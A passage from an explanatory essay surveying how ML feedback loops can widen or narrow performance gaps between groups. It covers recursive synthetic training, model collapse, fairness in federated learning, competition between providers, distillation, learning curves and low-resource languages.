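Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, examined what happens when there are no new human labels. They trained a sequence of image classifiers, each on labels the previous one had assigned, and a sequence of image generators, each on pictures the previous one had made. The pictures included faces and digits, and they colored the digits to create an artificial majority and minority.

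On the digits, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and the gap between groups widened on two common fairness measures. On one collection of faces, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, but those classifiers started out barely better than guessing, so the digit results are better evidence. The generators did more damage. On a collection of celebrity photos, they eventually stopped producing pictures of the gender that the researchers treated as the minority.

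A developer could easily miss this. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair. The company that checks its new recognizer against the old one's transcripts would have the same problem.

Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. It also let Wyllie and colleagues simulate groups withdrawing after bad results, by adjusting the mix of real data.

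Their remedy is a sampling method called STAR, which tries to represent each combination of group and label equally in training. For a batch of 100 images, STAR draws a pool of 125 and tries to take 25 from each of four combinations. If the pool contains only ten images of the rarest combination, STAR takes all ten and fills the other 15 places at random from the rest of the pool, mostly with majority images.

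STAR made the classifiers fairer on the digits and the celebrity photos by at least one measure. It didn't help with the other faces because the generator rarely produced images of some racial groups, and a sampling method can only select from the images available. STAR also uses the previous model's labels to sort images into categories, so picking minority images more often can expose them to more rounds of mislabeling. When half of the data was real, STAR made less difference because there was less damage to correct.

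Something similar can happen with text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. To test for bias, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose each person's profession from two options. The gender gap is the typical difference, across professions, between the model's accuracy for men and for women.

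Training on the human biographies had already raised this gap from 10.3 points to 13.2. The researchers tried four versions of the synthetic loop, and in three of them the gap ended between 17.9 and 19.4 points. In one of these three, the model at first recognized female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and the difference reached 43 points. In the fourth version, the overall gap rose to 18.8 points, then fell to 13.5. Overall accuracy also dropped from 80% to 72%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model got worse for everyone.

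Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model shows other signs of damage. The first round supports this, since in the version with the nurses the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the fifth round, however, that score had fallen from 42% to 32%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but much of that text was its own writing, which was presumably easier to predict. The model was tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

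### Learning from one's own correct answers

A developer that can check pseudo-labels can keep wrong ones out of the training data, but the data may still be uneven. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer picture-based questions, such as geometry problems. The model tries each question several times. A program keeps the attempts that reach the known correct answer, and the developer trains the next version on them.

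The model attempted each question eight times, so a question it always got right supplied eight training examples, a question it got right once supplied one, and a question it never got right supplied none. Although the original questions were spread evenly over five difficulty levels, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the examples the model produced, and the hardest was nearly absent. Over five rounds, questions the model always answered correctly took up a growing share. Its answers to the hardest questions also became 56.5% shorter, leaving less reasoning to learn from.

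Guo and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, but their evidence is mixed. Part of the shift could be progress, since a question the model used to get right one time in four joins the easy group once the model always gets it right. One model's average test score rose from 31% to 41% over the five rounds, so any Matthew effect was relative rather than absolute. The advantage also goes to easy questions, and it would affect groups of people unequally only if some groups' questions were consistently harder for the model, as requests in an unfamiliar dialect might be.

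The remedies are better evidence that the imbalance does some harm. Guo and colleagues tried four:

- capping the number of correct answers they kept for each question;
- repeating correct answers until every solved question appeared equally often;
- making extra attempts at questions the model often got wrong;
- starting new attempts partway through a correct solution.

With 16 attempts per question, repetition raised the first model's average score from 41.4% to 42.3%, and starting partway through raised it to 43.9%. For a second model, repetition raised the score from 49.6% to 51.9%, but capping lowered it to 47.9%, perhaps because it threw away useful variety.

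A different rule for choosing examples can favor the hard cases. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes a model that learns by correcting its own drafts. A critic skips satisfactory drafts, so training concentrates on the failures. Most of the improvement came on prompts the model had first handled badly, while scores on the easy ones fell by one to four points out of 100. Some of this would happen without any learning, because prompts that scored badly by chance tend to score better the next time. The hard prompts also had more room to improve. Still, the result shows that a model can learn from its own output without widening a gap.

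A deployed model that labels or generates its own training data could also lose users. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that keeps serving one group badly and so collects fewer queries from it. If the model also writes the answers for its own training set, the group would have both fewer examples and worse ones.

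### Model collapse and the original human data

Model collapse is a progressive loss of rare content when models train on the output of earlier models. If 1% of a model's texts mention an unusual hobby, and the next model trains on 100 of those texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. Once the hobby is gone, only new data from outside can bring it back. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) tested this with logical expressions, because a program can check whether they are correct. The models' output stayed correct but became less varied.

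Collapse removes rare data from any group, so an unusual surname in the majority group is as much at risk as one in a minority. Women aren't rare, so collapse alone would not remove them from a set of biographies, but a model can still become more likely to assume that nurses are women. Collapse and this kind of growing bias overlap when a group is small enough to be rare in the data. Even then, the outcome can be hard to predict. One of Wyllie and colleagues' digit generators drifted toward a shape like an 8, while the balance between the two color groups changed little.

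Preventing model collapse may not prevent bias. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own versions of US political news, and it became more right-leaning with each cycle. They tried overfitting the model, preserving some of the original data, and accumulating data from every round, but no method stopped the bias from growing, even when it controlled the collapse.

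How fast a bias can grow depends heavily on what happens to the original human data. Taori and Hashimoto's reasoning also works for cases with no new human labels. Suppose that each round brings a batch as large as the original dataset, and each model adds the same amount of bias to whatever was in its training data. The total, as a multiple of the first model's bias, is then:

| What each new model trains on | After 9 rounds of retraining | After 99 rounds |
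|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's labels | 10 | 100 |
| All data so far, with no new human labels | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, with people labeling half of each new batch | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If the developer discards the human data, the bias grows by the same amount each round. Keeping that data slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the human labels become a smaller and smaller share of the total. Only a steady supply of new human labels limits how large the bias can get. The growth would accelerate only if models distorted their data more as it became more lopsided.

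The most severe results in Wyllie and colleagues' experiments depend on discarding the original human data. Proskurina and colleagues also replaced all the full human biographies with synthetic ones, though some of these began with a passage from a real biography. Zhu and colleagues found disparities even though the human labels stayed in the training set throughout. The gender bias in Taori and Hashimoto's pictures doesn't depend on discarding human data either. Guo and colleagues kept the original questions and correct answers but had the model write all the reasoning in between.

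Briesch and colleagues found that adding fresh real data slowed the loss of variety but didn't prevent collapse entirely. In its 2026 review of earlier work, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* lists the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set as also affecting collapse. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research on image generators in which choosing only the best-looking outputs makes pictures more realistic but less varied.

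Filtering synthetic data is a particular problem for organizations with little data of their own. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an organization keeps only the synthetic examples that resemble its real ones. A hospital that has seen few patients with a rare condition may reject realistic synthetic records of such patients because they look unlike most of its real records. The filter speeds up the loss of the rare cases the hospital most needs. Qiao and colleagues reduced this loss by building a shared standard of comparison from several organizations' data, without any of them sharing raw records.

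## When the data-rich and data-poor are organizations

Organizations can be data-rich or data-poor, just as groups of people can. A hospital that has seen few patients with a rare condition could learn more from other hospitals' records. Privacy rules may prevent the hospitals from sharing those records, but they can still train a model jointly. A company short of data has more aggressive options, such as winning users from its rivals or copying their models' answers.

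### Training one model together

Federated learning trains one shared model across several participants who keep their data to themselves. The participants may be a few institutions or a large number of phones. The usual method, federated averaging, works like this:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains it further on its own data.
3. The participants send back their new parameters, but not their data.
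4. The server averages the parameters, weighting each participant by its number of records, and starts again.

*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) points out that this weighting gives more importance to participants with larger datasets. It amounts to average-loss training in which each participant keeps its own data.

Suppose two hospitals want to learn a cutoff for a blood test. Their laboratories use different equipment, so the best cutoff is 50 at the large hospital, which has 9,000 records, and 60 at the small one, which has 1,000. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best cutoff, the server's average, weighted by number of records, is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51. That is 1 above the best cutoff for the large hospital and 9 below the best cutoff for the small one.

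*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) describes a less obvious advantage that large holders also have. Participants train on small batches of records, so one with more records adjusts the model more often in each pass through its data. With batches of 100, the large hospital makes 90 adjustments and the small one makes 10. If each adjustment closes 2% of the remaining distance to a hospital's own best cutoff, then in each round the large hospital moves the model 84% of the way to its best cutoff of 50, and the small one moves it 18% of the way to its best cutoff of 60. The shared cutoff would settle at about 52 even if the server weighted the hospitals equally. With weighting by size, it would settle at 50.2.

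The small hospital might do better alone. If individual patients' best cutoffs typically differ from the hospital's average by 20, a cutoff learned from its own 1,000 records would usually be within 1 or 2 of the right value. A cutoff of 50 would serve it better only if it had fewer than about four records. Real models have far more than one parameter to learn, so the break-even number of records would be much higher, but a participant with plenty of unusual data can still lose by joining.

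### Equal performance or rewards for contribution

One idea of fairness is that the shared model should work equally well for every participant. This idea is most convincing for a public hospital network in which one hospital can't afford good scanners. Its patients are not to blame, and the network wants them to get the same quality of care as everyone else.

The other idea is that participants should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Carey and Wu imagine a hospital that has the same funding and equipment as its partners but chooses to spend less time and money on its images. If it gets an equally good model, its partners have less reason to put effort into their own images next time. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, accepts that such rewards may seem reasonable between companies of similar power. It objects that participants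 usually have unequal resources, so a small contribution may reflect poverty rather than laziness.

Rules that give better models to organizations that contribute more can create a Matthew effect. Suppose a clinic supplies 20% of the useful data and gets a model that is right 80% of the time, while its partner gets one that is right 95% of the time. Doctors at the clinic lose trust in the model and stop checking and recording its answers. The next year the clinic supplies only 15% of the data, so under the rules it gets an even worse model.

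Gao, Yao and Wei (2023) make a similar argument in *Anti-Matthew FL*, but they tested their remedy on fixed datasets, so their experiments don't show whether a worse model reduces what a hospital can contribute later. Taik and colleagues describe a related loop that starts with how developers measure contribution. Developers usually estimate how much each participant's data improves the shared model overall, so a hospital with rare cases may score badly even if the model needs those cases most. If the hospital gets a worse model as a result, its patients are harmed.

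Carey and Wu compared several methods with five participants learning to recognize traffic signs. One participant had almost entirely clear photos, while another's were almost all spoiled by lens glare. The researchers judged contribution by the quality of the data rather than the amount. These are the average accuracies for the two participants:

| Method | Worst data | Best data |
|---|---|---|
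| Each participant trains alone | 89% | 98% |
| Federated averaging | 94% | 97% |
| Equal performance | 98% | 98% |
| Priority to the worst-off | 88% | 75% |
| Reward for contribution | 46% | 98% |

The last method left the participant with the worst data far worse off than if it had trained alone, so it would have good reason to leave. An older contribution-based method was much milder, at 93% and 97%, so rewarding contribution doesn't always do this much harm.

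Giving priority to the worst-off participant also backfired, leaving it with a less accurate model than federated averaging would have. The method still scored highest on Carey and Wu's measure of help for the worst-off, because that measure compares the worst-off participant's change in accuracy with everyone else's, and the others had lost even more.

Equalizing performance did not lower average accuracy here, perhaps because all five participants were learning the same signs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drop in average accuracy varied widely. With intensive-care records from 11 hospitals, their method cut the standard deviation of accuracy across hospitals from 4.3 points to 2.0 and reduced average accuracy by only 0.3 points. They also predicted who had public health insurance, treating each US state and the District of Columbia as a participant. The standard deviation again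 fell by about half, but average accuracy dropped from 70% to 62%. Their method also limited differences between demographic groups within each participant, which may explain some of the loss.

### Equal gains from joining

Erraji and colleagues argue that equal performance is the wrong goal when some participants have harder data. If no model can get an error rate below 20% on one hospital's patients, equal performance requires an error rate of at least 20% at every hospital. They instead propose equalizing the loss gap, which is the shared model's loss for a participant minus the lowest loss the participant could reach by training alone. A negative gap means the participant gained by joining.

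Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the variance of these gaps. In one test, they spread handwritten characters very unevenly among ten participants. A moderate penalty reduced the variance from 0.033 to 0.020, while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.7%. The worst-off participant's gap also shrank from 0.106 to 0.073, but it varied so much between runs that the change may be due to chance.

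A strong penalty can leave every participant worse off. On a collection of clear and ambiguous digits, federated averaging gave each participant a better model than it could have trained alone. Adding a strong penalty cut the variance of the gaps from 0.081 to 0.005, but only by making the shared model worse for every participant than training alone.

A rule that gives every participant equal gains preserves existing differences between them. Suppose two hospitals would have error rates of 10% and 30% alone, and training a model together lowers each rate by five points, to 5% and 25%. That seems fair if the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. But if the hospital just has too few records, the rule treats a shortage of data as if it were a difficult task. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a hospital with few records can't reliably estimate how well it would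 do with more.

### Participants who are often offline

A phone's owner may have useful data but rarely be able to contribute it. Phones typically take part in federated learning only while charging and connected to Wi-Fi. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) used records of when 1,000 real phones met these conditions. More than 60% of the phones were available less than half the time, and 213 were available less than 5% of the time. Someone with no Wi-Fi at home may therefore have little influence on the shared model.

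Behfar and Mortier address this by having the server favor rarely available phones whenever they appear. A phone available 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one available 90% of the time, so the server picks the two about equally often in the long run. The server also gives extra weight to phones that have missed many rounds. Weighting can't fully compensate for long absences, since a phone available in 5% of rounds can't take part in 10% of them.

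The test divided a standard collection of small photographs among 100 simulated participants, each of whom had only two of the ten categories. After 50 rounds, the new method's average accuracy was 80%, compared with 60% and 68% for two earlier methods. Participation was also much more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.35 and 0.20 for the others. The coefficient is zero when the server picks everyone equally often.

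However, their main standard of fairness is less demanding than equal participation. It requires that participants get equal benefit per unit of time they are available, so a phone available 10% of the time needs only a ninth of the benefit that goes to one available 90% of the time. This resembles a reward for contribution, although people may have little control over how often their phones are available.

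Most research in this area uses simulated participants like these. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested their methods on data from a specific field of application. Most studies divided up standard datasets, which don't reproduce differences in funding, staff or equipment between real institutions. These studies also can't show whether a hospital would leave, or contribute less the next year, after getting a bad model.

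### Competing for users

Competing companies usually train separate models, each on data from its own users, and those users can switch. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model of a single provider, users who leave disappear. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when they can go to a competitor, which then learns from their data.

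Take the earlier example of two equally large groups whose ideal predictions are −1 and +1. A single provider predicts zero, and everyone has a loss of 1. Now suppose there are two providers, which start out predicting −0.1 and +0.1, and that half of each group uses each provider. In every round, users shift toward the provider with the lower loss for them, and both providers then retrain on the users they have. One of Dean and colleagues' rules for how users shift gives these results:

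| Round | Users with the better provider for their group | Predictions | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | −0.10 and +0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 60% | −0.20 and +0.20 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 77% | −0.53 and +0.53 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 97% | −0.93 and +0.93 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 99.9% | −1.00 and +1.00 | 0.00 |

A small initial difference still compounds, as it did with one provider, but now both groups benefit. Each provider gets better at serving the group it attracts, so nobody has to accept a model that compromises between the two groups.

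Dean and colleagues proved that the mean loss over all users never rises as long as users move toward lower losses and providers reduce the loss for their current users. If the losses are simple and bowl-shaped, each group uses a single provider in almost all lasting arrangements. In a simulation based on Californian census records, three providers predicted the commuting times of six racial groups, which ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population, and each group ended up using a single provider.

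The mean loss can be low even when one group is poorly served. Suppose that 45% of users need a prediction of 0, another 45% need 1, and 10% need 5. With two providers, the best arrangement is for one to predict 0.5 for the two large groups and the other to predict 5 for the small one. But the market may instead settle with one provider predicting 0 for the first group and the other predicting 1.73 for everyone else. This arrangement is also stable, because no group would gain by switching providers. The small group's squared loss is then 10.7, compared with zero in the best arrangement. A third provider could fix this, but in a simulation with 50 groups, adding providers lowered the mean loss while raising the loss for some groups.

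In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion by judging each provider on the whole population, including people who never use it. In their model, each user already prefers one provider, perhaps out of habit. The user chooses that provider with probability τ, and otherwise chooses whichever provider has the lowest loss for them. If τ is 0.7, this existing preference decides 70% of choices and loss decides the rest.

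They proved that if τ is at least one half, there are markets where a single model could serve the whole population almost perfectly, but at least one provider ends up with an arbitrarily high average loss across the population when providers learn only from their own users. For example, a translation service whose customers send it only contracts might translate contracts perfectly and never learn any medical terms. Hospitals would then have no reason to use it, so it would keep receiving only contracts. The theorem doesn't show that most markets are like this.

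Narang and colleagues also simulated markets using film ratings, product reviews and census records. They invented the users' preferences among providers, mostly by assigning similar people to the same one. Even when habit decided only 30% of choices, the gaps between providers' models and one trained on everybody were large. When habit decided 70%, one provider's model was about 60% accurate at predicting whether people in Alabama had jobs, roughly 18 percentage points below the model trained on everybody.

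The two papers describe much the same process but differ in what they measure. Dean and colleagues measure the losses that users actually experience, while Narang and colleagues look at how each model would perform for people who mostly use other providers. In the market the theorem assumes, users prefer the provider that serves them best, so specialization may not harm the users who choose a provider. It harms people who are stuck with a provider whose model was trained on other people's data, for instance because their employer chose it or because the provider that suited them closed.

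Whether competition protects a neglected group depends mainly on whether its members can switch providers and whether another provider finds it worthwhile to serve them. Specializing in different groups is an improvement if no single model can suit them all, but if one could, each provider is missing knowledge it could have used.

Neither paper shows whether the largest provider's lead will grow. In both analyses, providers eventually learn all they can from their own users, however few they have. A real provider with 1% of the market would have fewer examples, so it would make more errors from variance, which might drive away the users it needs.

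### Learning from a rival's answers

Narang and colleagues propose that a provider can escape this trap by *probing* its rivals. The provider samples inputs from the whole population, such as the profiles of typical film viewers, and collects its rivals' predictions for them. It then trains on these pseudo-labels as well as on data from its own users. This gives it data about groups even when it has few or no users from them, so the argument's second premise no longer holds.

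Which rivals to ask depends on what the provider knows. If most of them have good models, it can ask them all and take the median, which a minority of bad answers can't shift far. If it knows that one rival is good for everybody, it can ask only that one. If the rivals are all specialists, it can ask each one about the users who prefer that rival, but then it needs to know which provider each user prefers.

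In the Alabama simulation, this last kind of probing raised the weak provider's accuracy from about 60% to 78%, within about a percentage point of the model trained on everybody's data. It didn't take many questions; in a separate test, accuracy was 68% with five copied answers and 78% with 50. Probing still helped when some questions went to the wrong rival.

A provider that probes its rivals' models also copies their mistakes, as with any pseudo-labels, and Narang and colleagues' guarantee weakens as the copied answers get worse. The provider must also find realistic inputs for people it doesn't serve. The researchers considered only answers collected once, before further training. They suggest that if providers kept learning from each other's changing models, the result might be unstable in ways that resemble model collapse.

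Developers of language models do something similar on a much larger scale through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Narang and colleagues mention Alpaca, which its developers openly trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A follower can benefit from what the leader learned without having the leader's users, because it can write or collect its own prompts.

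Narang and colleagues note that distillation drew wide attention from policymakers and the press after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up with American ones. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without outputs from American models and compare the results.

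Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the leader. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and a leader that can detect and block such use can cut off this source of training data.

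## When a gap shrinks instead of growing

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing offsets the loop strongly enough to stop the gap from growing. Diminishing returns often do, because extra data helps a group less the more data the group already has. A group with little data can then catch up even if it supplies far fewer new examples than everyone else.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose that a speech recognizer's error for a group with n recordings is

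error = 0.05 + 2/√n

The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second falls as recordings accumulate, but it takes four times as many to halve it. If the majority accent starts with 10,000 recordings and the minority accent with 400, the errors are:

| Change in the data | Majority error | Minority error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 15% | 8 points |
| Both datasets quadruple | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
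| Only the majority's quadruples | 6% | 15% | 9 points |
| The majority's quadruples and the minority's halves | 6% | 19% | 13 points |

Improvement for the majority can't widen the gap much by itself. Even unlimited recordings would only lower the majority's error to 5%, for a gap of 10 points. The gap can grow beyond that only if the model gets worse for the minority. A company that keeps its old recordings won't lose any, so the last row applies only if the company trains only on recent data or if old recordings go out of date.

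If the company keeps everything, one more minority recording initially lowers the minority's error as much as 125 more majority recordings lower the majority's. The gap then shrinks as long as the minority supplies more than one in 126 new recordings. The minority has supplied one in 26 so far, so bad service could cut its share of new recordings by three quarters and the gap would still shrink.

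Statisticians often use curves of this form, a constant plus an inverse power of the sample size. *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012) describes how Mukherjee and colleagues estimated such curves by training on small subsets of their data, measuring the error on the rest, and extrapolating to larger samples. The form is exact for ordinary linear regression but may be only approximate for classification.

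The power is one half in the example, but *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains that it is small in problems with many dimensions. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five datasets and found powers from about 0.02 to 0.54 for a group's own data. With a power of 0.1, quadrupling both datasets would shrink the gap by only 13%.

Some learning curves also plateau before a sudden improvement, which can happen even with the perceptron, a simple early neural network. In that case, the group with more data would improve first, and the gap would widen suddenly before it closed.

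### Data, error and benefit

A smaller gap in error doesn't always mean a smaller gap in how much people get out of a system. Suppose that dictating 100 words takes a minute less than typing them, but each wrong word takes six seconds to fix. Dictation then saves time only if the error is below 10%, and people who would lose time by dictating type instead. In this table, both datasets quadruple twice:

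| | Start | After quadrupling | After quadrupling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 10,000 and 400 | 40,000 and 1,600 | 160,000 and 6,400 |
| Gap in recordings | 9,600 | 38,400 | 153,600 |
| Errors | 7% and 15% | 6% and 10% | 5.5% and 7.5% |
| Gap in error | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Seconds saved | 18 and 0 | 24 and 0 | 27 and 15 |
| Gap in seconds saved | 18 | 24 | 12 |

When the data quadruples for the first time, the gap in error halves while the gaps in data and benefit grow. The recognizer improves more for the minority, but not enough to be useful to them. When the data quadruples again, the gap in benefit also shrinks, even though the gap in data is now 16 times its original size.

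Whether the loop continues probably depends more on benefit than on error, because people presumably keep dictating if it saves them time. A company that measured only errors could see the error gap halve and still lose its minority users.

### When one group's data helps another

Groups can also converge because a model learns about one from another's data. Suppose that 20 features of a recording, such as the speaker's speed and pitch, affect vowel length in the same way in both accents, but each accent has its own baseline length. For a linear model of this kind, Rolf and colleagues showed that the expected squared error is roughly

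group error ≈ σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

As before, n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number of examples, while σ² is the noise and d is the number of shared features. The majority's recordings help the model learn the 20 shared effects, so only the baseline depends entirely on the minority's own recordings. With 400 minority recordings out of 10,400, the minority's error is about 0.4% above the noise. A separate model for the minority would have to learn all 21 numbers from those 400 recordings, and its error would be about 5% above the noise.

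If the model had only one baseline for both accents, the majority's recordings would pull it away from what suits the minority. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies cases like this, in which adding one group's data makes a model worse for another. It shows that this can happen even if the same rule is right for both groups. A moderate number of examples from a group with noisier data can make the model less accurate for the other group, though the harm fades as more of them are added. Separate baselines solve the problem with the accents. When the same rule is right for both groups, splitting them would waste useful data, so it is better to change how much weight each group's examples get.

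They also trained a simple model to pick out five-star book reviews, adding reviews from another genre to see how accuracy changed. The extra reviews tended to lower accuracy only when the model already had plenty from the genre being tested, and the drop was small.

The vowel cutoff shows why. Suppose the best cutoffs for two accents differ by only 1 millisecond, while individual speakers vary with a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds. A cutoff learned from n of a group's own recordings has a variance of 100/n. A cutoff borrowed from a very large group has almost no variance but a squared bias of 1. Borrowing therefore helps a group with fewer than 100 recordings and hurts one with more. Groups with the least data gain the most from borrowing, which tends to narrow the gap. But if the best cutoffs differ by 20 milliseconds, the squared bias is 400, and a group would do better using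 even a single recording of its own.

Alloula and colleagues proved a limit on how much a group's share of the data can affect accuracy. Suppose that, for people with the same diagnosis, the probability that a model's internal representation has any given property differs by at most ε between two groups. If a developer retrains only the model's last layer, changing the groups' shares can change one group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, a group's accuracy can change by at most four percentage points.

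They illustrated this with a model that sorts digits into even and odd. Its accuracy on red digits barely depended on how many it was trained on, because color is irrelevant to the task, but its accuracy on low digits fell sharply when it was trained on fewer of them. More obvious explanations, such as a group's small share of the initial training data, did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than 20% of that data, but adding more of them later did not improve the model's performance on them.

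Adding data from a very different source can make a model worse. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that combining dissimilar sources of health data sometimes reduced both overall accuracy and performance for the worst-off subgroup. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second dataset worsened performance for the worst-off group in 43% of cases. It attributed this to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, if most patients at one hospital are ill, a model may learn to treat the look of that hospital's scans as a sign of illness.

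Larger models don't reliably solve these problems. When Rolf, Packer and colleagues trained small language models to detect toxic comments, adding layers sometimes increased the harm from other groups' data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object could be misleading clues. The correlation between a model's size and its accuracy was 0.52 when both clues were right, but 0.16 when both were wrong. Models trained on more data did better in every subgroup.

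### People who arrive anyway

A group also keeps supplying a minimum amount of data each round if new members keep arriving, however badly the model works for them. For example, many people will try the dictation feature on a new phone without knowing how accurate it is. If 1,000 speakers with the minority accent do so each round, and each supplies one recording, their error stays at or below 11.3% on the learning curve above. If the company also keeps old recordings, the minority's total grows by at least 1,000 per round and its error approaches 5%.

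A group's share of the recordings can still become very small, because the floor applies only to their number. Suppose two groups have equal arrivals, but everyone in one leaves after a single round while the other retains 99% of its users each round. By Zhang and colleagues' formula for long-run group sizes, the first group makes up only 1% of users.

A steady number of arrivals therefore limits the errors from having too few examples, but it may not prevent a compromise that favors the larger group, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation.

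### Five kinds of feedback loop

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 papers and sorted feedback loops by what a model's decisions change. They then simulated each kind of loop with a recommender that decides which of 1,000 users see an item, such as a video. In every simulation except the feature loop, users in group 1 were on average more interested in the item than users in group 2.

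| Loop | What decisions change | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Badly served speakers leave | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The people themselves | News recommendations shift opinions | The groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | What the system records about people | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial bias against group 2 disappeared |
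| Model | Which examples enter the training data | A bank sees repayment only on loans it makes | Predictions became accurate for both groups, but much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A high interest rate makes default likelier | Predictions became too high for group 1 and too low for group 2 |

The sampling loop used the same rules for leaving and joining as De Pasquale and colleagues' recommender. Group 2 reached 89 users after 10,000 steps and stayed there. Group 2 was slightly larger at the start, and its disadvantage was that fewer of its members wanted the item, so this isn't a clear case of a Matthew effect in data.

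At the start of the feature loop, the system underestimated group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate new information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps the bias was close to zero. A loop can therefore correct an initial bias if the new information is accurate.

In the model loop, the recommender started with no information about who would click, and it learned only from the people it showed the item to. It soon showed the item mostly to users who had clicked often before, most of whom were in group 1. Occasionally someone in group 2 also had a high enough click rate, and these few cases eventually made the predictions accurate for that group too. Retraining reduced the under-representation of both groups in the data, but group 2 got bad predictions for much longer. Pagan and colleagues note that there is no model loop if the system's decisions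 don't affect which examples it receives.

### When groups do not converge

The kind of evidence a decision produces can affect whether an early disadvantage corrects itself. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer learns about two workers by giving them tasks. Suppose worker A has a 52% chance of being good and worker B a 50% chance, so the employer gives A the first task.

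If good workers have a 10% chance each month of a conspicuous success and bad workers have none, a month without one lowers A's chance of being good to 49%. B now looks better and gets a turn. But if bad workers have a 10% chance each month of a conspicuous failure and good workers have none, an uneventful month raises A's chance of being good to 55%. B then has to wait until A fails, which may never happen. A lender that can make only a limited number of loans may be closer to the second case, because a default is more conspicuous than another month of payments.

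In the extreme case, a group supplies no new data, like the applicants whom the bank always refused, so diminishing returns can't help it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows that this exclusion can start by chance, if unprejudiced employers' first few observations make minority workers look worse than they are.

Groups with different irreducible errors won't fully converge either. If the constant in the minority's learning curve is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the gap approaches five percentage points as both groups supply more data. With the earlier dictation figures, the majority would eventually save almost 30 seconds per 100 words, while the minority would never save any time.

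A loop can also reduce a group's new data gradually. Suppose the company starts with the same 10,000 majority and 400 minority recordings, keeps them all, and gets 10,000 more from the majority each round. The minority supplies 200 in the first round, and that number halves each round afterward. The minority's total never passes 800, so its error can't fall below about 12%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.3 over the first four rounds, then slowly widens toward 7.1 as the majority's error keeps falling. A company that stopped measuring after four rounds would think the gap was closing.

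## Large and small languages as a test of the whole loop

Languages are a useful test of the argument because there is at least some evidence on every step. Chatbots and translation programs learn mostly from web text, which developers collect again for each new generation of models. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text or speech available for training. If a model works badly in such a language, speakers may switch to English when they use the model, or the web may fill with the model's clumsy translations. The next model would then have fewer or worse examples of the language.

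### How much text each language has

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly half of all web content is in English, although only 5.1% of the world's population speaks it natively. Keenable's automatically generated report, *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, gives figures for some smaller languages, based on 2026 statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic has about 35 million and 0.0046%. English therefore has roughly 600 times as many pages per native speaker as Gujarati, although many of the English pages come from second-language speakers. The 1.7 billion in the report's title is a rougher figure, because the report gives sources for speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages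 included in it.

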